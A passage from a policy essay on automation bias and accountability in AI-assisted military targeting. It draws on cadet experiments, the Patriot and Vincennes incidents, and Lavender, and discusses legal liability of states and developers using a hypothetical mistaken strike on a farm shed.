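*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides the main baseline, a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

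People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

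| | West Point cadets | Young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

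The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the young adults, but they were also better at the task. The young adults scored 52% in practice, where chance is 50%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap between the groups.

They also conclude that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, but that conclusion looks unreliable. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The percentages are based on 516 rounds, nearly all of that total. The 44.4% figure therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

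The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when they didn't. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard the greater trust in the "tested" adviser as well judged, because testing is a good reason to rely on a system. But in the experiment that adviser was wrong just as often as the one without that description, so the cadets were responding to the description. The farm-shed army had a similar description, a 98.5% accuracy figure for enemy bases that didn't apply to farmland.

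### Shooting at a camera

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet played a gunner covering a patrol by remote control and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

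The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong, and the cadets often misjudged what they saw. If the estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, those for the sharper footage in one series of clips imply that cadets made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. That means they shot most of the people carrying cameras, and accurate labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes.

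Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. A similar warning might have helped the farm-shed operator. But if a warning also makes people ignore good advice, civilians lose whatever protection the software offered them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### What these tests leave out

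In the aircraft test, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice, but the farm-shed operator looked at the shed only because the model had already labeled it a launcher. Disagreeing is harder when the advice comes first, so the results may underestimate automation bias in systems that work this way. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody had a chance to act without advice.

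No participant in either experiment had a superior waiting for an answer, had worked through hundreds of correct alerts that week, or expected anyone to die. The cadets were students, and at West Point fewer than half of those invited took part. Paul Lushenko and others have done some research on American military personnel, but it mainly concerns attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues, it shows that personnel trust AI in theory but are cautious about how it should be used and overseen.

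Neither experiment used a language model. An aircraft adviser gives a one-word answer, but a language model can write several fluent paragraphs explaining why a building is probably a command post. We can't tell from these results whether such explanations would make officers more critical or easier to persuade.

### Patriot and Vincennes

The best-known operational failures involved older, rule-based systems rather than trained models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. The jet's friend-or-foe signal had apparently failed. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, that the system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad,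 and that training had not prepared the crew to recognise false alarms. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that operators were trained to trust the software.

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of the opposite fault. On 3 July 1988 this American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The navy's own investigation suggests something less deliberate. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the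 ship, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. They may have misread the display without ever deciding to overrule it. (Relatives' lawsuits over the shootdown bear on what developers owe.)

A person was in charge of the decision to fire in both disasters, so human approval did not guarantee safety even with simpler software. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that investigators could read the logic of these older systems afterwards. An army can then narrow a missile criterion that is too broad and tell every crew about the change, but the farm-shed crew had no such rule to question.

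### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender, Israel's system for scoring people in Gaza, is the most disputed recent example. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had flagged 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10% of cases. Keating recounts in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

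At that speed, one person working without a break could go through all 37,000 names in less than nine days. Such a system is likely to flag men whose habits merely resemble a fighter's, and the check could hardly detect that kind of error, though it could detect when the system had flagged a woman by mistake.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Based on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that checks lasted seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

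The disagreement affects who is to blame. If reviewers had time but approved names without checking them, they failed at their job. If the army set a 20-second pace or accepted a 10% error rate, its senior officers made that choice, and reviewers who followed the procedure were not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that an order to trust software more than its accuracy warrants is a failure of the organisation.

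### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer in that position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish also points to the automation, which left them little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency.

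Devitt (2022) applies the idea to military AI. People often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", soldiers who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose organisation has put them in a position where they can't decide well. Some become detached from the work and stop feeling that the decision is theirs. Others become what Devitt calls extreme moral witnesses to the harm, or suffer moral injury, lasting distress at having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Devitt expects the public to want these operators punished, while the people who built and fielded the system face little scrutiny.

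The operators themselves may expect the reverse. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because it seems to share the burden if things go wrong. If Devitt is right, that comfort is false. (Experiments on whom observers actually blame are a separate body of evidence.)

Devitt's conditions for blame, which resemble Aristotle's conditions of control and knowledge, help distinguish a scapegoat from someone who is at fault. The farm-shed commander could refuse the strike and had a drone available, so the term "crumple zone" only partly fits. It would fit very well if the army had allowed only 20 seconds per alert and provided no drone.

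### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, held the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to give people control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, describes armed forces using AI to help with decisions beyond identifying targets, including what force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

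American commanders reply that AI supports the "kill chain" and doesn't control it, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports. Both sides could be right, because an officer can make every final decision and still have no basis for making those decisions well.

Speed makes recommendations harder to check. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If ten officers had shared the approvals and worked around the clock, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. The real time per target may have been much longer, since staff can prepare and review targets long before a war, but then somebody has to recheck that the older information is still true.

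Two days after the hearing, CNN published a case in which human review nearly failed. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report from the spring of 2026, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship. According to Keating's summary, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, the report was "entirely false", and military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the mistake. One source thought the incident had almost started a war.

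The CNN story doesn't make clear how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered, so it is uncertain whether the AI or the analyst was mainly at fault. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who now studies wargaming at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from. Once an analyst has put their name on such a report, readers higher up see a colleague's assessment and may not know that it needs the checks they would apply to a machine's output.

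### What would give people real control

ARI urged Congress in June 2026 to require that a person approve every target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Others also propose training, a second source of evidence and a real power to refuse. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others.

West Point cadets, who get some training in AI, followed wrong advice less often than other young people. But the academy also selects its students, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training made the difference. They also cite design research showing that the most effective measures get people to verify an output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A screen that highlights part of a picture as "evidence of a launcher" might therefore make people more likely to trust a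 wrong recommendation.

Somebody has to build these checks into daily work. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) argues that such systems fail most often where people interact with machines, even if the technology is sound. It calls for specialists who make sure that users understand what a display means and can question it. Its historical example is the Japanese navy in the Second World War, whose reuse of codewords helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway.

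The case of Stanislav Petrov suggests that a second source of information is a better safeguard than extra time alone, which did not prevent the mistaken strike in Kabul. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, which was also not a trained model, reported an American missile launch. Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed any. Both grounds for doubt came from outside the warning system, and he was in a position to act on them.

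The second source also has to reach the person who decides. Investigators of the strike on a school in Minab found that an analyst's warning note had gone unnoticed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Requiring more people to approve a recommendation adds little protection if they all rely on the same output. Suppose an operator, a legal adviser and a commander each miss one wrong alert in ten. If they judge independently, one wrong alert in 1,000 gets past all three. If the adviser and the commander accept whatever the operator passes on, one in ten does. In the farm-shed case, three people handled the alert, but the identification came only from the software.

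Some recommendations are much harder to check than others. If a model recommends striking a launcher, a drone can show whether the launcher is there. Müller and colleagues point out that when a system predicts an imminent enemy attack and a government strikes first, nobody can ever find out whether the prediction was right. A second source may still help people assess such a prediction, but they cannot learn from experience how far to trust the system.

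### Which checks would have caught the farm-shed error?

| Check | Extra time | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator says what the object is before seeing the model's label and score | Almost none | Probably, because a long roof was visible and a launcher was not |
| A second model, trained on pictures from the same bases, examines the image | Seconds | Probably not, because it would be likely to rely on banks too |
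| The legal adviser reviews the strike | None, since this happened | No, because the adviser took the identification as given |
| The commander asks how often alerts in this district have been right | Minutes | Perhaps not, because on the third day there were few results to go by |
| The commander asks where the army tested the system | Minutes | Not directly, but the answer would have been a strong reason to wait |
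| An engineer edits out the bank and runs the model again | Minutes, with the right software | Yes, because the score drops from 0.94 to 0.08, but somebody must first suspect the bank |
| A drone looks at the site | 40 minutes | Almost certainly, if the crew reports what it sees and doesn't set out to confirm a launcher |

The operator could have doubted the alert without any new technology. If the army had required operators to state whether they could see the target themselves, the commander would have had a reason to send the drone. The army, rather than the commander, was responsible for setting that requirement.

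## What does the deploying military answer for?

An army makes many decisions before a commander receives an alert, including whether operators must state what they can see. It chooses the task, tests the system, sets the alert threshold and sometimes retrains the model. It also decides how many people check the output and how quickly, and it alone knows where it will use the system. In the farm-shed case, a better decision at almost any of these points would have prevented the strike. International law can hold a state responsible for its forces even when no soldier is guilty, but only if the state has broken a rule. Many of those rules require the state to take care, so a harmful outcome does not by itself break them.

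### Six decisions before the alert

The army bought a system to find launchers and treated its alerts as identifications. It could have given the same model a smaller task, such as choosing where to send drones. The mistake about the shed would then have wasted a 40-minute flight.

In the army's trials, as in the integrator's, the launchers stood beside banks. Finding the fault would have taken little work. If the model flagged half of all long sheds beside earth banks, testing it on five pictures of such sheds would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of exposing the fault. If it flagged only one in ten, 29 pictures would give a 95% chance. Showing that a model is safe takes more work. If it makes no mistakes on n pictures, testers can be about 95% confident only that its error rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 pictures of farmland without a mistake,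 which is still a small job for an army with access to satellite pictures.

The configuring unit set alerts to appear above 0.90, and the shed scored 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 would have hidden this alert, but also some real launchers. Where to set it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let W be the harm of striking the wrong object and M the harm of leaving a real launcher alone. If an object is a launcher with probability p, striking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W and holding back has one of p × M. Striking does less harm only when p is above

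t = W / (W + M)

If every alert led to a strike, setting the threshold at 0.90 would mean treating a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed launcher. If the army thought a wrong strike was 49 times as bad, the matching threshold would be 0.98. The unit may never have made this comparison, but the threshold it set still determined how much risk farmers would bear.

The formula works only if a score of 0.94 means a 94% chance, and neural networks often give scores that are too high, especially for scenes unlike those they trained on. An army can check this by comparing past scores with what was there. Without that comparison for farmland, the configuring unit had no sound basis for any threshold.

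The army itself could also have fine-tuned the model on pictures of farm banks without launchers. But a deployer that retrains a model becomes a developer too and has to test the model again.

The number of staff and drones an army supplies limits how many alerts it can check. Suppose the system raises 60 alerts a day and a drone needs 40 minutes to check each one. One drone running nonstop can check 36, so an army that supplies only one has decided in advance that 24 will go unchecked. In the farm-shed case a drone was free, but nobody had the job of questioning the identification. The army could have given somebody that job, or banned strikes based on the software alone.

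Only the army knew that it would move the system to a farming district. If the army had responded to the testers' note about farmland by adding a setting that blocked alerts outside tested regions, the shed would never have appeared on the operator's screen.

These decisions make a strong case for holding the army responsible as an organisation. It had the control that the integrator lacked and the knowledge that the commander lacked, although that knowledge was in an annex that the configuring unit hadn't opened. An individual might plead ignorance, but that is a weak excuse for an organisation that decides who must read what.

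### Does the law require a review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

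Lawyers dispute whether article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. The launcher model fires nothing, and armies don't hold legal reviews of maps or binoculars, which also inform attacks. But article 36 also covers "means of warfare", a wider term than "weapon". Müller and colleagues, writing about systems that advise governments on whether to go to war, think such systems should arguably follow the same rules as weapons. They see a difficulty in doing this because nobody can settle in advance how the system will behave in every circumstance. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, favours treating a "kill chain" run by software as a weapon system in its own right.

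The comparison with maps is weakest when the identification rests entirely on the software, as it did at the farm shed. An officer draws a conclusion from a map, whereas the model supplied the conclusion itself. A review would probably not have rejected the model outright, because it worked near enemy bases, but the review could have set a condition, such as requiring a second source before any strike on farmland.

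It is also unclear when a model counts as a "new" weapon. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function. If that applied to every update, a model retrained weekly would need 52 reviews a year. A state could avoid this by deciding beforehand which changes require a review, for example those that worsen the model's results on a fixed set of test pictures. However, the launcher model failed after the army moved it, unmodified, to a different landscape, and it is hard to call that a new weapon.

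### How the state answers for its soldiers

Under article 91 of the protocol, a state that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. The rule goes back to a Hague convention of 1907, which also binds the United States. The International Law Commission's articles lead to the same result, since an army is an organ of the state. The government in the farm-shed case could not avoid responsibility by proving that the configuring unit had ignored an order to read test reports. The integrator's work before the sale does not normally count as the state's conduct, but the state's decision to use the product does.

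A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, because its responsibility depends on whether its conduct fell short of its obligations. The Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war, decided a similar case in 2004. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft had dropped cluster bombs on the area around a school in Mekele, in northern Ethiopia. The commission did not find that Eritrea meant to hit civilians, and it recognised that the pilots and programmers were very inexperienced and that the aircraft's computers might have contained the wrong targeting data. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, and it did not have to decide which programmer or pilot was at fault.

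Unlike a criminal court, a tribunal judging a state can add together everything the state's forces knew, did and failed to do. In the farm-shed case, that includes the annex, the free drone and the missing farmland test, so the state would probably be in breach.

### Careful mistakes

In a careful version of the same strike, the army tests the model on 300 farmland pictures without an error. When an alert appears, the commander sends the drone, and its crew reports a launcher under netting. The object is actually farm machinery, and the strike kills twelve people. The army did everything feasible, so it has probably broken no rule on precautions and owes no reparation. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can still violate the separate ban on attacking civilian objects. The International Law Commission's articles don't settle this, because under them, whether a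 breach requires fault depends on the underlying rule. Some proposals would make states pay regardless of fault.

Early decisions can also limit which precautions count as feasible later. The law judges feasibility at the time of the attack, so an army that bought the alerts but no drones could argue that it had no way to check the shed, even though this resulted from its own budget decisions. One reply is that the army has a duty to take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, but it is uncertain how far that duty covers earlier decisions about purchasing and staffing.

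### The American rules

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and go through realistic testing. The military services must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for further tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that commanders and operators need training in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions.

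The directive applies only to weapon systems, including those whose software picks out possible targets for an operator. It would therefore apply to the launcher model if the army had built it into the controls of an armed drone, but probably not if the model ran on intelligence software at a headquarters.

The strictest safeguard, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, applies only to autonomous weapons, and some defensive ones are exempt. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive most of the requirement "in cases of urgent military need". An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or intended surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The launcher model only made recommendations, so the army could move it to farmland without a new review. If the model had fired the missile itself,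 the move might have triggered one.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and the directive incorporates them. Under the first, personnel remain responsible for "the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". That includes testers, procurement officers and commanders, but it doesn't assign a particular decision to any of them. The others concern unintended bias, methods that staff can understand and audit, reliability, and the ability to switch a system off. The reliability principle calls for defining a system's uses clearly and testing it within them throughout its life. An army that followed it would have either tested the launcher model on farmland or not used it there.

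Two documents changed the policy in 2026. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued one of them, a strategy for an "AI first" force. It directs the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

In June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. It also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This strengthens the case for holding the deployer responsible, because a government that takes away a developer's power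 to stop a misuse can hardly blame the developer for not stopping it.

The memorandum also calls for robust systems, which it defines to include maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The launcher model would have failed that standard. But the accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention mistaken strikes. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with an outside regulator.

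Some senators want firmer safeguards. In a letter to Hegseth, Ruben Gallego (2026) warned against an update that shortened testing, and asked how it would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations. He also asked which staff were working to reduce civilian harm from such systems (the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff before the Minab strike). The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Coons and Reed (2026), would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying military AI.

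### Britain's approach

The British defence ministry's policy, JSP 936, covers AI across defence, not just weapons. Under principles it published in 2022, the ministry must define who is responsible for each part of a system throughout its life, including when it redeploys the system in a new context. In the farm shed case, that would mean a named person answers for moving the system to farmland.

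A training card produced with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory, applies these ideas to a case much like the farm shed. In *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a commander under time pressure approves a strike that a system recommended on the basis of flawed data about civilian movements. The card describes accountability as shared: the developer answers for the system's accuracy, and the military organisation answers for training, guidelines and a culture in which people question its recommendations. Commanders remain "ultimately accountable for their actions" but should have tools that show them how uncertain a recommendation is. The card is teaching material, not policy, and it doesn't set out how a court should divide liability. Still, it gives the organisation duties of its own, whereas the first American principle covers only personnel.

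### What the GAO found

GAO examined how the Pentagon puts its principles for responsible AI into practice. In 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memo with six "tenets", and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. The central Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance, and the services and agencies carry out most of the work. Dividing the work this way creates a problem of many hands within the deploying military, where it is hard to tell which body is responsible for a harm.

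GAO surveyed ten of these components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and NGA. Each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Its main results also appear in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

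| Question about the project or component | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Had it set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 had |
| Had it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 had |
| Had the office identified risks of using the system in operations? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Did the project's requirements match the six tenets? | 4 said they did not |
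| Would anyone monitor the system continuously after fielding? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |

The survey covered fewer than 3% of the 378 AI projects the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, and GAO warned that the results don't represent the department as a whole. Officials were also describing their own projects, some of which were at an early stage. The four offices that had identified no risks are more worrying than the six that had, which NPR lists among the causes for concern, because a careful office looks for risks. The three "don't know" answers matter because monitoring is how an army would discover that its alerts on farmland were wrong.

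Some military services lacked the means to check their models. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps said the Pentagon's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. A deployer in that position can't search the training pictures for earth banks, but it can still run its own tests.

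The central office had filled only three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division by February 2026, and its officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write the charter and address the staffing shortage, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

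Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Ignoring them is therefore not in itself a breach of international law. But a lawyer for victims could use the memo as evidence that the Pentagon considered such monitoring practicable. In January, Hegseth argued that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be right for some uses, but it means accepting more errors in exchange for speed, a decision that the officers who later work with the system did not make.

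### Objections to blaming the institution

A state can owe reparation while a court-martial tries the commander for negligence, so holding "the army" responsible doesn't have to let officials escape responsibility by blaming each other. An army can also make it harder to shift blame by naming in advance the person responsible for each decision, as the British principles suggest.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to select a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the aircrew should not bear responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had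 misinformed them. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced a criminal trial.

Holding a state responsible is useful even though nobody can imprison it and taxpayers fund any compensation, because punishment is only one purpose of responsibility. A state that has broken international law must also stop any continuing breach and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it won't happen again. In the farm shed case, that could mean withdrawing the model from farmland until somebody has tested it there, whereas convicting the commander would leave the model in place for the next commander.

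Immunity is a more serious obstacle, because it prevents most victims from enforcing what the state owes. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes wartime combat activities and claims that arise abroad. NSPM-11 expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. Suing in another country's courts rarely works either. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over Nazi war crimes. The victims' own government can bring a claim, but that may take decades. The International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible in 2005 for its army's conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022.

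Immunity can block a lawsuit, but the state still has the duty, and its own courts sometimes hear such cases. In 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled farmhouse in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not adequately explained why it considered the building a military target. To justify the farm-shed strike to such a court, a government would need more than a score of 0.94, so it would have reason to keep test results and operating logs.

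Governments often prefer to pay voluntarily without admitting fault. After the hospital strike in Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, or about $249,000 per victim. That settlement ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead in Belgrade, again without accepting legal liability. The amounts seem to depend heavily on whether a government is pressing the claim.

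Unlike legal claims, voluntary payments don't require families to prove that anyone broke a rule, so money can reach them within weeks, even if everyone involved was careful. But the army decides whether to pay and how much, and it doesn't have to explain what went wrong or stop using the model in the farming district.

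## What does the developer answer for?

The families of the twelve farm workers can hardly sue the army, but the integrator is a private company and has no state immunity. A criminal conviction is unlikely unless somebody at the company knew about the fault and kept quiet. A civil claim for compensation is more promising. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court removed one of the main obstacles to suing military contractors, and new European rules on defective products cover software from 9 December 2026.

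### Knowledge, profit and distance

The integrator chose the 2,000 pictures and knew they came from permanent bases. It measured the model's error rates, which the army could learn only from the company or from its own trials. It also earned money from the sale, and it could have corrected the fault once for every customer. If 40 units use the same model, one test on banks without launchers protects all of them, so their commanders don't each have to discover the problem.

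However, the integrator did not pick the target or see the picture of the shed. It didn't know that the army would move the model to farmland, and it may have had no way to find out after the sale.

The base-model maker is even further removed from the error. Its model might be used to sort fruit, read X-rays or find launchers, and nobody can test every use of a general model. It also did not help choose the launcher pictures. But it licensed the model for military use knowing that such models can rely on the background of a picture, so it seems fair to expect it to warn customers about that weakness. It would be unreasonable to expect it to discover the specific problem with the earth banks.

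The integrator can therefore reasonably cite its distance from the battlefield as an excuse for the strike, which it did not order, but not for skipping the test on banks, which it could have run in its own office.

### Did the programmer cause the deaths?

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was allegedly watching television on a phone. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber and charged Vasquez. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, Bo (2024) treats the case as typical of a tendency to blame users and overlook developers, and asks whether the programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons could cause a crime in the legal sense.

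Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. The engineer who selected the launcher pictures meets this test if a model trained on a balanced set wouldn't have flagged the shed. Many other people also meet it, including the procurement officer who signed the contract, so legal systems narrow the test. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state law, the question in cases of recklessness or negligence is whether the result was within the risk that the defendant knew about or should have known about. Under some German theories, it is whether the defendant created or increased the kind of risk that the offence exists to prevent.

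Bo draws on these theories to propose two conditions. The programmer must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and preventing it must have been part of the programmer's job. Bad algorithm design could meet both conditions, but wrong labels from another company's staff or an enemy's unexpected change of tactics usually would not. Responsibility for a hack depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen it and protected the system against it. A gap of months between the programming and the strike does not by itself rule out responsibility, especially as programmers may update a system during an operation and then know much more about the particular attack.

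The engineer's job was to choose and test the pictures, so the second condition is easy to meet, but the first is harder. Bo assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about the robustness of training data to have duties of diligence over it. That seems too generous for image recognition, where specialists have known about shortcuts since 2004.

A defence lawyer would add that the commander's decision came between the programming and the deaths. In many legal systems, another person's free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation. But the commander was not informed about the banks, and the integrator expected its customers to act on a score of 0.94.

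### The guilty mind

Knowledge and intent are the larger obstacle to prosecuting a developer. Bo concludes that a programmer's negligence in war cannot lead to criminal responsibility, whereas the negligent programmer of a self-driving car could be charged with negligent homicide. A national prosecutor might consider charging the integrator's engineers with ordinary homicide instead of a war crime, but would have to show that the country's law covers deaths in a foreign war.

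| What a prosecutor would have to prove | Evidence in the farm-shed case |
|---|---|
| The choice of pictures contributed to the strike | Strong, if retraining on a balanced set removes the error |
| Preventing this kind of error was the defendant's job | Strong for the engineer who chose and tested the pictures, weak for the labeller |
| The defendant could have foreseen the risk | Fairly strong, because the research on shortcuts was public |
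| The defendant knowingly took an unjustified risk (where recklessness is enough) | Weak, because nobody had tested the model on banks without launchers |
| The defendant intended an attack on civilians, or was virtually certain of one (for most charges at the ICC) | None |

Careless data selection usually doesn't meet the requirements in the last two rows. The engineer knew in a general way that models can learn shortcuts, but didn't know that this model had learned one. The ICC can't try the company because it tries only individuals.

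### Helping someone else commit a crime

Bo's chapter leaves out aiding and abetting, the usual charge against a supplier. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Nazi concentration camps. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, who had sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq a chemical for making mustard gas. Both courts found that the supplier knew what the customer would do with the product.

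The Rome Statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal could convict someone even without that purpose, if they gave substantial help knowing that it would assist a crime. The integrator's engineers don't meet either standard, because they thought they were helping the army destroy launchers. And if the commander made an honest mistake, there may have been no crime for them to assist.

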